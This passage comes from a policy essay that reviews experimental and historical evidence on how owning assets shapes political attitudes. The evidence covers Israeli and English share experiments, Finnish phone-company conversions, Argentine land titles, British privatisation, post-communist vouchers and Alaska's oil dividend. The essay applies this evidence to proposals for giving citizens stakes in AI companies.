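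The Israeli experiment also included settlers in the West Bank, who could lose their homes under a peace agreement that gave up territory. The estimated effect on their votes was zero, as it was in the Jerusalem region. Of the people in these experiments, settlers are the most similar to workers whose jobs AI threatens, because they could personally lose a great deal from a policy that may be good for the country. Learning about the economy may not be enough to persuade people in that position.

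However, the sample included only about 100 settlers, and both areas are very religious. Religious voters throughout Israel mostly voted for their usual parties, even though their attitudes to peace concessions changed as much as other people's. Party loyalty may therefore explain why the settlers' votes didn't change.

Owners didn't need to make money for their views to change. In England, 38% of investors lost money and 25% gained, but there was little sign that the two groups reacted differently. In *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (2025), Jha, Shayo and Weiss returned to the Israeli data and found that owning assets raised the proportion of people who said that most people can be trusted by about 6 percentage points, from 24%. Trust rose whether their assets had gained or lost value. However, the shift in votes towards the left was larger for assets that had done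 better.

No Israeli asset lost more than about 12% during the experiment. AI share prices could fall much further, and people who came to trust the industry while prices were steady might feel cheated after a crash.

A year after the Israeli experiment, Jha and Shayo reached 943 of the original participants and asked how they would vote if an election were held that day. Those who had received assets were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose the left and 3.1 points less likely to choose the right. According to VoxEU's account of the English experiment, the shift in economic values also largely persisted for a year. By then the participants had been paid and had no stake from the experiment left to protect. If ownership works by teaching people something, a government could change their views without keeping them invested for life, but it would need to get their attention at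 the start.

### Trading, holding and the choice of company

The two experiments that shifted opinion required people to trade, or at least make a decision, every week, while the one that found no average shift let them hold their shares passively. Trading may explain the difference. The results from the Israeli vouchers fit that idea, because people with fewer shares but the same weekly routine changed their views about as much as those with more.

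But the Starbucks experiment differed in several other ways. It used a smaller stake and a much smaller sample. Its participants were business students who already knew something about companies, and they answered questions about a minimum wage, on which many people have firm opinions. No experiment here gave two groups the same shares and let only one group trade, so the importance of trading is still a reasonable guess.

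Most proposals to give people a stake in AI would create passive owners. Citizens with part of a public wealth fund and children with government accounts would be more like the students who got a monthly email about Starbucks than the Israelis who checked prices every week and would lose money if they forgot. On this evidence, a fund that citizens never have to think about would probably change their views very little.

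People may also learn different things from owning shares in one company than from owning the whole market. A broad index falls when investors expect trouble for the economy, so following it draws attention to national events. The price of one company's shares also depends on its products, managers and rivals. The Israeli experiment used both indexes and single companies, but the companies were large banks and telecoms firms that depend heavily on the national economy, and its questions were also about national policy.

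Bernard and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether owners of one company would side with it against a particular law. An owner of OpenAI shares voting on a rule for AI developers would face a similar choice. An owner of an S&P 500 fund would be more like the Israelis who held an index, and might welcome a rule that reduced AI companies' profits if it made AI cheaper or safer for the hundreds of other businesses in the fund.

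### Energy shares, and the missing test with AI

A later experiment involved something closer to a conflict between an industry's profits and the public good. In *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave some Americans shares in fossil-fuel companies and others shares in renewable energy. Their 2024 plan, *The Impact of Financial Market Exposure and Climate Disclosures*, called for 3,800 participants, 1,400 of whom would receive nothing. Half the real-money portfolios would start with fossil-fuel shares and half with renewables, each worth $50 or $100. Another 500 people would invest play money.

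People who received portfolios became more supportive of action against climate change. They were 9% more likely than the comparison group to agree that human activity is a significant cause of climate change, according to Stanford FSI's *The Effects of Financial Exposures on Support for Climate Action*, an account of a seminar Jha gave in October 2025. The effects were strongest among people who had doubted climate change, and they lasted at least eight months. Hanlon and colleagues think learning was the main cause, as in Israel. Participants read more financial news and got better at predicting which companies harmed the environment.

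This is encouraging for anyone who worries that shareholders will defend their industry, but the overall effect averages people with fossil-fuel shares and people with renewable ones. The fossil-fuel group is the better guide to AI, and the researchers had expected renewable shares to improve climate attitudes more. Participants could also trade between the two kinds of company from the middle of the experiment, so those who started with fossil-fuel shares did not have to keep them.

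Eight months later, participants who had received portfolios were also more likely to favour climate policy based on building clean energy and housing over policy based on regulation, local control and using less energy. According to Stanford FSI's account, they also became more likely to donate to climate causes, but mostly no more willing to eat less meat or change how they travelled to work. If that carried over to AI, owners might take its dangers more seriously but still prefer investment in safer systems to limits on what companies may build. They might also be reluctant to accept disruption in their own daily lives.

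None of these experiments assigned people shares in an AI developer and then asked them about AI. The closest ones included shares in large technology companies. Some English participants traded shares in companies such as Apple, and their views changed about as much as those of participants with British or European shares, but the questions were about economic fairness and finance. Some of the business students received Microsoft shares as part of the comparison group for students given Starbucks shares.

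Researchers could test the question directly by giving people AI shares, shares in the whole market or the same value in cash, and letting only half of those with shares trade them. They would need enough participants whose jobs AI can already do, such as translators and customer-service staff, to measure the effect on them separately. If the effects were as small as those in England, each group would need well over a thousand people.

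### How a lifelong stake in AI would differ

Experiments of this size leave out the hardest part of the political problem, which is that people may own shares in an industry that threatens their jobs. Receiving £50 of shares in a carmaker did not make participants more likely to lose their jobs to that carmaker, whereas someone displaced by AI would receive dividends from the industry that displaced her. The results for Israeli settlers are weak evidence that views move less when a policy threatens something people can't easily replace, but voting on peace talks is very different from losing a job to AI.

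The effect of owning a stake could weaken or strengthen over time. People give a good deal of attention to an unexpected gift that arrives with weekly instructions, but may give almost none to a fund that has existed since their childhood. But a stake that grows for thirty years could become large enough for self-interest to matter. Evidence on long ownership has to come from natural experiments, such as one in Finland, in which real events gave property to some people and not to similar others.

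People who volunteer for these studies are also unusual. Bernard and colleagues could have recruited 403 students, of whom 280 agreed to take part. About a fifth of the Israelis who were due to receive assets never took them up. A public scheme would include everyone who finds shares boring or distrusts them. They might have the most to learn, but they would be the least likely to look at their accounts.

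An experiment compares a few owners with non-owners in a country that otherwise stays the same. If every citizen owned part of the AI industry, newspapers would report the fund's value, and parties would compete over how to spend it. Politicians could attack a proposed safety rule by telling voters how much money it would cost each of them. A universal stake could therefore affect attitudes far more than a private gift of $100. The politics could also hurt the companies, if politicians campaigned for a larger public share.

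The source of the shares might also matter. In the experiments, they came from university researchers who asked only for survey answers in return. A stake in OpenAI would come from a company with a strong interest in how it is regulated, or from a government that had bargained with it. Some people would see that as a sign that the industry was willing to share its gains, and others would suspect that it was trying to buy their support. The experiments can't show which reaction would be more common.

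## Privatisation, demutualisation and land titles

Governments, courts and companies have sometimes turned large numbers of people into owners at once. Many of these people received far more than the $100 or less that the experiments handed out, and researchers could study their views years later. In the two cases that allow the fairest comparisons, ownership made people somewhat more right-wing or more trusting of markets. The programmes that governments designed to win support have had more mixed results, partly because many of the new owners sold.

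Selection is a serious problem here. Kaustia and Torstila found in *Stock market aversion?* (2011) that a moderate left-wing voter in Finland was 17 to 20% less likely to own shares than a moderate right-wing voter with similar income, wealth and education. They argue that some left-wing people stay out of the stock market because of their values. Natural experiments in Finland and Argentina avoid this problem.

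### Telephone customers in Finland

In much of Finland in the early 1990s, anyone who wanted a landline had to buy a certificate in the local telephone company. These companies were mutuals, meaning their customers owned them. Three of the 17 telephone mutuals demutualised, becoming ordinary companies with shareholders, and listed their shares on the stock exchange in 1998 and 1999. In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013) used these conversions to study how owning shares affects the way people vote in elections.

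Each certificate became a fixed number of shares, regardless of how much the customer used the phone. At the end of the first day's trading, the shares from one certificate were worth €3,088 in Helsinki, €2,145 in Tampere and €262 in central Finland. The three companies had more than 400,000 customer-owners. The Helsinki cooperative alone had about 348,000 members in March 1999, according to Elisa's *Share history*. These customers already owned part of a phone company, and the listing let them look up its share price in the newspaper. About 120,000 of the people who received shares had not owned listed shares before.

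Kaustia and colleagues compared election results in about 2,300 postcode areas in 1995, before the conversions, and in 2003, after all three. The converted areas were richer, more urban and already more right-wing than the rest of the country, so comparing their vote shares directly would have been misleading. The three researchers looked instead at how much each area changed between the two elections, and adjusted for changes in its wealth, income, education, unemployment, age profile and other traits. They did this in two steps:

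**share ownership = π × conversion + local traits**

**right-of-centre vote = α × share ownership predicted by the first step + local traits**

Both equations also allow for permanent differences between areas and for national swings between elections. The first estimates how much a conversion raised share ownership. The second uses only the part of ownership that the conversions explain, which leaves out shares people bought because they were becoming more right-wing anyway.

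In the fullest version of the 2013 model, conversion raised the proportion of people who owned shares by 71%, and a 10% rise in that proportion increased the vote for the National Coalition Party, the main centre-right party, by 1.3%. Together, these effects raised the party's vote by 7.8%, or from 12.5% to about 13.5% in an average Finnish area. In the converted areas, where the party had about 22%, the same proportional rise is about 1.7 percentage points. The final version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, published in 2016, gives an increase of 1.7 to 2.7 points.

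Kaustia and colleagues checked whether the converted areas were already drifting to the right by matching each one with areas that had similar residents, similar support for the party in 1995 and a similar change in support since 1991. The party's vote still grew by about 10 to 14% more in the converted areas. Leaving out regions that had never had a telephone mutual made little difference. Turnout may have risen slightly, but probably not enough to explain the whole gain, so some people must have switched parties.

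A shift of about two points is large relative to the number of new shareholders. Share ownership rose by about 10 percentage points in the converted areas between 1995 and 2003 and by about 2 points elsewhere, so the conversions created roughly 8 new shareholders for every 100 inhabitants. If only these people had changed their votes, roughly one in five of them would have had to move to the National Coalition. In Jha and Shayo's Israeli experiment, only about 5 in every 100 people who received assets changed sides. Some of the Finnish shift probably came from people who already owned other shares or from relatives of the new shareholders, and some may have had causes that the researchers didn't measure.

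### Why wealth does not explain the Finnish votes

People with €3,000 of shares owned the same part of the same company before and after the conversion, and the researchers adjusted for changes in local wealth. This makes it harder to explain their votes as an attempt to protect their money.

The conversion made the property easier to sell, which may have made some people feel richer. People in the converted areas sold more, but areas with more selling did not reliably move further to the right. Around 75 to 85% of recipients still had their shares three years later.

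Taxes also changed slightly. Customers of the Helsinki company lost an untaxed discount of about €60 a year on their phone bills, and the company made about the same amount in taxable profits instead. At a corporate tax rate of 26%, that cost each owner €15.60 a year. Cutting the rate by one percentage point would therefore have saved each owner an extra 60 cents a year, which is a weak reason to change parties.

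The final version of the study includes a better test, because some mutuals became ordinary companies without listing their shares. If wealth, easier selling or tax had caused the shift in votes, those conversions should have caused it too. They didn't produce the same shift, and *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* concludes that owning publicly listed shares was essential to the effect.

Kaustia and colleagues think the listing made people notice that they were owners. A shareholder may follow economic news more closely, give it more weight when she votes, or start to think of herself more as an investor than as a phone customer. This fits the Israeli experiment, where financial self-interest also explained the results poorly. But the Finnish study has no data on what individuals read or thought, so the researchers inferred the role of attention by ruling out other explanations, and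 nobody has observed it directly.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the statistical tests treat each of the nearly 400 converted postcode areas as a separate case, although they all belonged to the regions of just three companies. Helsinki and Tampere had a technology boom in the late 1990s, centred on Nokia. If the boom made people there more favourable to business in ways that local income and wealth don't capture, some of its effect would be wrongly attributed to phone shares. Matching areas on their earlier votes can't remove this problem, because the boom came later.

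Even so, the Finnish result is probably the best evidence that ownership can shift votes outside an experiment. It is also evidence against the idea that a stake changes attitudes when people can't see its value. The old certificates were a claim on a real company, worth thousands of euros in Helsinki, but votes shifted only when the certificates became shares with a public price. A citizen's part of a public wealth fund that pays no dividend would be much more like the certificates, while an account with shares in the citizen's own name would be more like what the Finns received in 1998 and 1999.

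The shift to the right was still there at the election of March 2003, after the technology bubble had burst and telecoms shares had fallen heavily across Europe. Falling prices evidently don't always turn new shareholders against markets, although a crash in AI shares might be worse because AI could be taking people's jobs at the same time.

### Squatters who got land titles by accident

In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the edge of Buenos Aires. They had organised through the Catholic Church and divided the land into small plots. They believed the state owned the land, but it consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984, the province passed a law to take the land, compensate the owners and give the squatters legal titles.

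Eight owners accepted the compensation, and families on their tracts got titles between 1989 and 1991. The other five owners went to court. One lawsuit ended in time for families on that tract to get titles in 1997 and 1998, but the other four were still unresolved more than a decade after the first families got theirs. Whether a family got a title therefore depended on the decision of a landowner it had probably never heard of when it chose its plot.

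For *Property Rights and Beliefs* (2004), Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky surveyed 313 households that had arrived before the owners decided. Families with and without titles lived in the same neighbourhood and had started out similar in age, education, nationality and distance from the nearby creek. Some families had missed out on a title because they had moved away or not finished the paperwork, and these families might differ from the rest. The researchers therefore based their estimates on which families had been able to get a title, whether or not they took it up.

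They asked four questions about how the world works, and a polling firm put the same questions to the general population of Buenos Aires.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed without the support of a large group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| Most people who work hard do better than those who don't | 74% | 79% | 73% |
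| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |

Land titles made people more individualist and more materialist, and perhaps more trusting. The difference on hard work is small enough to be chance, and the difference on trust is borderline. On average, people without a title gave 1.84 market-friendly answers out of 4, compared with 2.30 for people with one and 2.34 for the general population. Very poor families with titles thus answered much like the average resident of the city. *The Formation of Beliefs*, a 2007 article by Di Tella and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion.

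Families who got their titles around 1990 and those who got them in 1997 or 1998 gave similar answers in the 2003 survey. The effect lasted about twelve years, so it was more than excitement over a windfall.

The titles didn't change people's views on how society should work. Di Tella and colleagues asked whether it was fair to pay an efficient bricklayer more than a slower one with a larger family to support. They also asked whether a family should be allowed to occupy land its owner wasn't using, an issue squatters knew from experience. People with and without titles gave much the same answers. If AI shares worked the same way, an owner might come to believe that the AI economy rewards individual effort and still think it wrong for companies to replace their staff with AI.

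The families with titles hadn't changed their beliefs simply because they had learned more about Argentina, since their neighbours had access to the same news, phones and local activities. Di Tella and colleagues lean towards the idea that people adopt beliefs that suit their situation. The squatters had won the land by acting together, yet those who gained most from it were more likely to say that a person can succeed alone. That belief suited their situation because they no longer needed the group, while families still waiting for titles did.

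Another reading is that the families without titles became less favourable to markets. They had spent nearly twenty years in a legal dispute while people a few streets away became owners, which could have made them less trusting. The study can't separate the effect of getting property from the effect of watching neighbours get it. This suggests that an AI ownership scheme that leaves people out could make them more hostile than having no scheme, a risk that equal shares for everyone would avoid.

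A land title also does more for its owner than any AI stake on offer, because it protects a family against eviction, while shares in an AI company don't make their owner any less likely to lose her job. The survey didn't ask about parties, votes or regulation, so how far the new beliefs would have changed policy is unknown. Some titled households also lost their formal status, as Galiani and Schargrodsky documented in *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (2016), a later paper on the same families.

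### Why a government might sell shares too cheaply

Some governments have transferred property in order to change how people think, which was not the aim in Finland or Solano. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, wrote in her memoirs that privatisation was one of the main ways of reversing the effects of socialism. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) presents a formal theory of why a government with this goal has reason to accept a low price for what it sells.

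The theory assumes a right-wing and a left-wing party. The voter in the middle of the income scale decides elections and favours the left because she gains from redistribution. The right wants to sell state companies, but the left could tax or regulate away their profits if it wins later. Neither party can bind itself or its successors, so a promise to leave the companies alone has little credibility.

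The government can get around this by giving the middle voter something to lose. She will switch to the right if:

**value of her shares × percentage fall in their value under the left > what she gains from redistribution**

Suppose redistribution would bring a voter £100 and the left's policies would cut the value of her shares by 20%. With £200 of shares she would lose only £40, so she would still vote for the left. She would stop doing so only if she held more than £500 of shares, because her loss would then exceed £100.

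She may not want that many shares. She has little money to spare, and the shares are risky because the left might win. The government can tempt her by charging, say, £300 for shares worth £500. It also has to limit how many each person can buy, or wealthier investors will buy them all. Economists call the low price underpricing and the limit rationing.

Greater inequality makes the plan more expensive. In *Machiavellian Underpricing*, an earlier version of the theory, Biais and Perotti explain that a poorer middle voter has less to invest and would gain more from redistribution, so the government has to discount the shares further or, at the extreme, give them away. They also find that strong political constraints at the outset can make the plan impossible.

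AI shares that companies donate to the public would already be at that extreme, because people would pay nothing for them. But the theory also requires each voter to receive enough shares. The $147 from a 5% stake in one company is far too little, since a voter would come out ahead from any redistribution worth more than that to her, even if the company became worthless. With the $20,600 from Sanders's proposed fund, a policy that cut AI share prices by 20% would cost her about $4,100, and a party that wanted to protect the industry could campaign on that loss.

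The plan also fails if people sell their shares. A voter who sells for a quick profit keeps the money but no longer cares what the left would do to the share price. Gratitude might still influence her vote, but it isn't part of the theory. A public wealth fund avoids this problem, because citizens can't sell their part of it.

The theory depends entirely on financial self-interest, but the best evidence on small stakes suggests a different motive. In Finland and Israel, people changed their votes when they had almost no financial reason to. Governments that spread shares widely may have correctly predicted which way new owners would shift politically but misunderstood the reason.

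### British shares and council houses

The British state sold more than £50 billion of assets between 1979 and 1995, not counting housing, according to Cook's *The Evolution and Performance of UK Privatization*. The proportion of workers employed by publicly owned industries fell from 7.2% to under 2%. The number of individual shareholders rose from around 3 million in 1979 to around 10 million by the end of the 1980s, although many of the new shareholders owned shares in only one or two companies.

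The sale of British Telecom in November 1984 shows the theory's main elements in practice. More than two million people bought shares at 130 pence, with only 50 pence due at first. The partly paid shares ended their first day of trading at 93 pence, an 86% gain on the initial payment. The government limited how many shares each person could get and offered small investors bonus shares if they held on for three years. Many buyers in these privatisations sold at a profit instead. British Airways, privatised in 1987, lost more than half of its original shareholders within about a year.

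The sales never made privatisation popular. According to Saunders's *Privatization, Share Ownership and Voting* (1995), almost four in ten voters supported some privatisation in 1979, when little had been sold, and fewer than one in six wanted more nationalisation. Support for further sales had fallen to 30% by the 1987 election, after the government had sold British Telecom and British Gas. In a survey of 828 people in 1989, the year of the water sale, 57% opposed the government's privatisation policies and less than a quarter supported them. Eighteen months later, 52% were opposed and 30% in favour, an improvement that may have been due to chance.

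Yet Saunders reports that Labour, which opposed the sales, was the party that lost votes over them. McAllister and Studlar (1989), in *Popular versus Elite Views of Privatization*, had also concluded that the Conservatives made modest electoral gains from privatisation, but found little public demand for it before it happened. People mostly accepted an industry's existing ownership, public or private, and their views about particular industries were inconsistent.

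Biais and Perotti's work suggests that an unpopular privatisation could hurt the party that opposed it by giving voters shares they feared losing. Labour went into the 1987 election with a plan to exchange private shares in British Telecom and British Gas for new securities. A voter could disapprove of the sale of British Gas, buy £300 of its shares anyway and then dislike the idea of a Labour government taking them back. If AI shares worked like this, people could remain suspicious of the industry and still vote against a party that threatened their stake.

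That explanation is plausible, but people who bought shares were already more likely to be Conservatives. If assets make people more Conservative, a person's support for the party should rise after she acquires some. Robinson tested this in *Does the accumulation of assets shape voting preferences?* (2025) with an 11-year panel that followed the same British people over time. Changes in the number or total value of a person's assets had no relationship with her support for the Conservatives. The well-known link between property and Conservative voting seems to come mostly from differences that existed before people acquired the property.

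This makes it harder to generalise from Finland. Both studies remove permanent differences between people or places, but they reach different answers. This may be because becoming a shareholder for the first time matters more than adding to existing holdings. In the Israeli experiment, too, people who had not recently traded shares changed their views the most. But the British panel counted several kinds of assets, which people mostly acquired by choice and often gradually, so it can't show whether an unexpected gift of listed shares would have changed their views. It does suggest that steady saving is unlikely to have a large effect, and an AI account that grew quietly for decades would resemble that kind of saving.

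Council house sales transferred much more to each family. From 1980, council tenants had the right to buy their homes at a discount of a third of the value, rising to half for long-standing tenants. On a £20,000 house, a 40% discount was worth £8,000, which was then more than a year's average pay. Relative to pay, that discount was several times larger than a $20,600 stake would be for an American earning $60,000. About a million households had bought their homes by the late 1980s, and the total has since approached two million.

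Roemer's worry about shares came partly true for houses within a generation. About a third of the homes that families bought ended up with private landlords, according to the New Statesman (2017). The families who sold had often done well, but the new occupants paid rent to investors.

### Czech and Russian vouchers

Post-communist governments applied the theory in its extreme form by distributing industry almost free. In 1992, adults in Czechoslovakia could pay about a week's wages for a booklet of voucher points and use them to bid for shares in state companies. More than eight million people took part. Most did not know which companies were worth owning, and investment funds offered to choose for them. One of the best-known groups, Harvard Capital and Consulting, promised to pay people ten times what the booklet had cost. Funds received about 70% of the points in the first round.

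The funds gave a few managers control over companies that millions of people supposedly owned. Banks in which the state still held large stakes ran many of the biggest funds. Some managers moved companies' assets into private firms, a practice Czechs called tunnelling, and small shareholders could do little to stop them.

In October 1992, Russia began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. High inflation was eroding people's savings, and many sold their vouchers for cash or put them into funds that collapsed. Others used them to buy shares in their own workplaces. Employees and managers together took majority control of most privatised firms, and managers then bought up many of the workers' shares. In 1995, after the voucher scheme, auctions gave a handful of businessmen control of large oil and metals companies. The auctions used a different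 method, but they left many Russians with the impression that the whole privatisation programme had been a swindle.

Václav Klaus, the Czech politician behind the voucher scheme, led his party to victory in June 1992. Bidding was still under way and nobody had received a share, so any votes the vouchers won came from people's hopes for the scheme. His party came first again in 1996 and lost to the Social Democrats in 1998, after a currency crisis and a scandal over party funding. In Russia, almost the entire population had received vouchers by December 1993, but the main reformist party won only about 15% of the party vote that month, behind Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalists. The Communists came first in 1995.

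These elections are weak evidence about ownership because wages, prices and jobs were also changing drastically. A Russian who voted for the Communists in 1995 may have been thinking about her unpaid salary rather than her voucher. Still, Russia shows that nearly universal ownership can fail to prevent a backlash when living standards are collapsing. That is closer to the situation AI companies fear than Finland's, where the new shareholders were mostly living through good times.

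The vouchers also show that a formal claim can mean little. Holders had to exchange them for shares in a company or fund they knew very little about, and then trust whoever ran it. People who received AI shares through an equally complicated scheme could blame the industry for their losses. A single fund that held every company would spare them the choice, but they would still depend on honest managers.

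### What the new owners defended

A government or company that hands out shares probably hopes that the recipients will side with the company itself, but there is little evidence that they do. The Finnish study measured votes for national parties, not shareholders' views on telephone regulation. In Britain, most people opposed the water sale even though five years of privatisations had turned millions into shareholders. Decades later, polls regularly find that most Britons want water back in public ownership, and few of them still own the shares that the government sold in 1989. OpenAI should not count on a gift of its stock to protect it from a specific rule that people want.

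The Conservatives did better for a while after selling the shares, but the advantage faded. Labour won the 1997 election with its strongest support ever among homeowners, many of whom had bought their council houses under Thatcher. Labour had dropped its historic commitment to public ownership in 1995 and no longer threatened anyone's shares or house, so people could vote for it and keep what the Conservatives had sold them.

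The new shareholders may therefore have changed British policy more by helping to persuade Labour to accept privatisation than by keeping Thatcher's Conservatives in office. Labour had many other reasons to move to the centre after four election defeats, so it is impossible to say how much the shareholders mattered. If giving people AI shares led both parties to quietly abandon plans to tax or restrict AI companies, a researcher who looked only at whether the new owners voted for the party that gave them the shares could miss that effect.

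Housing is the clearest British example of owners defending the value of what they own. The New Statesman argues that the rise in homeownership created a class of voters with an interest in ever-higher prices, and that both Labour and Conservative governments concluded that building more homes would win few votes. This is a journalist's interpretation and hasn't been put to a test like the Finnish one. But it fits the pocketbook rule, since a house is often worth several years' pay and its owner knows roughly what it would sell for. People who bought £300 of shares had much less reason to base their politics on the share price.

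Gratitude to a party does not explain Finland's market-wide shift to the right. The phone companies decided on the conversions at their own general meetings, and Kaustia and colleagues found no sign that politicians had planned them. The National Coalition and the Centre Party, both on the right in Finland, each gained votes. The squatters' new beliefs were about money and individual success, not the province that had granted the titles. In both places, ownership seems to have changed people's general outlook more than their loyalty to a particular party or government.

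Effects lasted longest where people kept the property and could see that it was theirs. Most Finns still had their phone shares at the 2003 election, and the families in Solano lived on the land they owned. Many Russians had given up their vouchers within months. But keeping the property may matter less than it appears, because the Israelis who had to sell before the election still voted differently.

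If AI stakes became as valuable to ordinary people as their homes, politicians might avoid any rule that lowered AI share prices, much as they have avoided building enough houses to bring prices down. But while high house prices mainly hurt people who don't own a house, whom owners can outvote, AI disruption would also hurt people who held an equal share of a universal fund.

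## The Alaska Permanent Fund and its dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal yearly dividend from a public wealth fund built on oil money. It is the closest model for an AI fund that pays a citizen dividend. Alaskans became strongly attached to the payment, and their attachment probably helped protect the fund as well. There is much weaker evidence that the dividend made them like oil companies more.

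### How the fund works

Most of Alaska's oil comes from land the state owns, and the companies that pump it pay the state a royalty, a share of the oil's value. In 1976, Alaskans voted two to one to put at least 25% of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Goldsmith (2011), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, calculates that this deposit was only about 10% of the state's oil revenue, because Alaska also taxes the companies. The legislature can spend what the fund earns but not the money paid into it.

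The APFC, a state corporation, invests the money around the world. About a third of the fund was in shares in May 2024, according to APFC's *Our Performance* (2024), and most of the rest was in bonds, property and companies that don't trade on a stock exchange. After its latest audit, APFC (2026) valued the fund at $91.9 billion as of June 30, 2026. That is about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, six times as much per person as Sanders's AI fund would hold.

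The 2026 dividend was $1,200, including a one-off $200 for energy costs, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The regular $1,000 is about 0.8% of a resident's share of the fund. The 2025 dividend was also $1,000, then the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, Juneau Independent (2026) reported.

Alaskans therefore own part of a diversified fund that oil paid for, rather than part of the local oil industry. The fund may include some companies that drill in Alaska, but its value depends mainly on world markets. In the year to June 2026, it received $535 million in new royalties and made about $10 billion on its investments. If royalties had been 10% lower, it would have received $53.5 million less. At a 5% payout, that would cost each resident about $3.60 a year, mostly through less money for public services.

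Oil prices affect the payment more through the state budget than through the fund itself, where their effect is slight. The extra $200 in 2026 was meant to share the higher oil revenue that followed the US-Iran war, according to KSTK (2026). In 2022, residents each received $3,284, including about $650 in energy relief. The Juneau Empire reported that they received $1,312 a year later, after a budget dispute. Alaskans therefore have some reason to connect high oil prices with the money they receive.

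### Loyalty to the dividend

Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, at first wanted something closer to share ownership. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith, 2010), a conference paper, describes Hammond's plan to give adults one share for each year they had lived in Alaska, up to 25, with each share paying $50 a year. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan because it treated newcomers worse than long-standing residents. The legislature replaced it with equal payments, which no organised group supported at the time.

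Most Alaskans supported the dividend once they had received the money. In a survey for an early study of the dividend, 60% of Alaskans called it a good idea and 10% a bad one. In September 1999, the state asked voters whether it should use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. The governor and most legislators had endorsed the plan, according to Deseret News. Voters rejected it by 83% to 17%, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (1999). Turnout was 42%, so about a third of registered voters voted No.

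The plan's text, published by the Alaska Legislature, guaranteed a dividend of at least $1,700 for only two years, after which it would drop to about $1,340, even though the question seemed to leave the dividend alone. Voting No was therefore also a way to defend the dividend. Some No voters may have cared more about keeping money away from politicians, and the result doesn't show which motive mattered more. The vote was only advisory, and the legislature already had the power to spend the earnings. Goldsmith sees the governor's decision to ask voters anyway as a sign of how nervous politicians had become about the dividend.

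The 1999 plan contained no income tax, so voters did not have to say whether they would pay one to keep their dividend. In a 2017 telephone survey of 1,004 Alaskan voters, 64% said they would rather have the state collect more income tax than end the dividend if it had to raise money for public services, compared with 29% in 1984 (Economic Security Project, *What a New Survey from Alaska Can Teach Us about Public Support*, 2017).

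Self-interest explains part of this. BIEN, a network of basic-income researchers and advocates, reports that 72% of people with household incomes under $50,000 preferred to keep the dividend, as did 82% of those who were "barely surviving". But 58% of people with household incomes over $100,000 also preferred to keep it. Many of them would probably pay more in income tax than they received in dividends, although the question did not specify a tax rate and a family of four gets four payments.

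The Economic Security Project promotes basic income, and some of the survey's wording favoured its cause, such as the statement that "as owners of the Alaska Permanent Fund" residents were entitled to equal shares of its earnings, which 84% agreed with. The project says 90% supported paying every full-time resident, while BIEN reports 72%. Only 50% supported paying millionaires. Alaskans clearly like the dividend, but the survey doesn't reliably show how many of them think like owners.

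### The dividend against schools and taxes

In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend, cutting the payment from $2,052 to $1,022. By 2017, the state had $1.2 billion in revenue for a $4.3 billion budget, according to *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017). Goldsmith had written in 2011 that no legislator would propose a smaller dividend, for fear of never winning another election.

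Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend. Walker had other troubles, so the dividend cut may not have been what ended his career. Voters who cared about the dividend may have helped elect Dunleavy, but the legislature did not go back to the old formula, which gave residents about half of the fund's average earnings.

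The dividend now competes directly with public services for money. Each year the state may withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value to pay for both. According to APFC's *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund supplies more than 66% of the state's annual revenue. Alaska still has no state income tax or general sales tax, so legislators who want more money for schools often have to take it from the dividend.

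In April 2026, the Alaska House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). Negotiators later settled on $1,000 plus the $200 energy payment. The dividend goes to more than 600,000 people, so each additional $100 costs over $60 million. In September, the state announced $115 million for schools from surplus oil revenue (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*). That money would have added about $190 to each dividend.

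Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues against funding the government through dividend cuts because they work like a tax of the same amount on everyone, which takes a larger share of income from poorer families. If a family of four loses $1,000 per person, it loses 8% of its income if it earns $50,000 but only 1.6% if it earns $250,000. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20 to 40%.

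An AI dividend could lead to similar fights if the government wanted to cut everyone's payments to help workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

### Does the dividend protect the fund?

Hammond expected the dividend to create a "militant ring" of recipients who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. Goldsmith largely agrees. People move in and out of Alaska so often that many have little interest in saving for its future, but an annual payment gives them a reason to care about the fund now. Legislators added $7 billion that the constitution did not require, although they could have spent it on their own projects. Goldsmith thinks Alaska would probably still have a fund without the dividend, but a much smaller one.

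Alaska's other big savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, offers some support for this. It holds money from settled oil disputes and has never paid a dividend. After oil prices fell in 2014, the state spent most of it, while the money paid into the Permanent Fund stayed intact. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because the state created the reserve for emergencies and the constitution forbids spending the Permanent Fund's principal.

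Marks is more sceptical. By 2016, the state had paid out about $21 billion in dividends. If it had kept and invested that money, Marks estimates, the fund would have been worth $135 billion in 2017 instead of $55 billion. He accepts that recipients protected the fund from bad investments and reckless spending, but doubts that the protection was worth $80 billion. Alaskans did, however, have the use of the $21 billion in the meantime.

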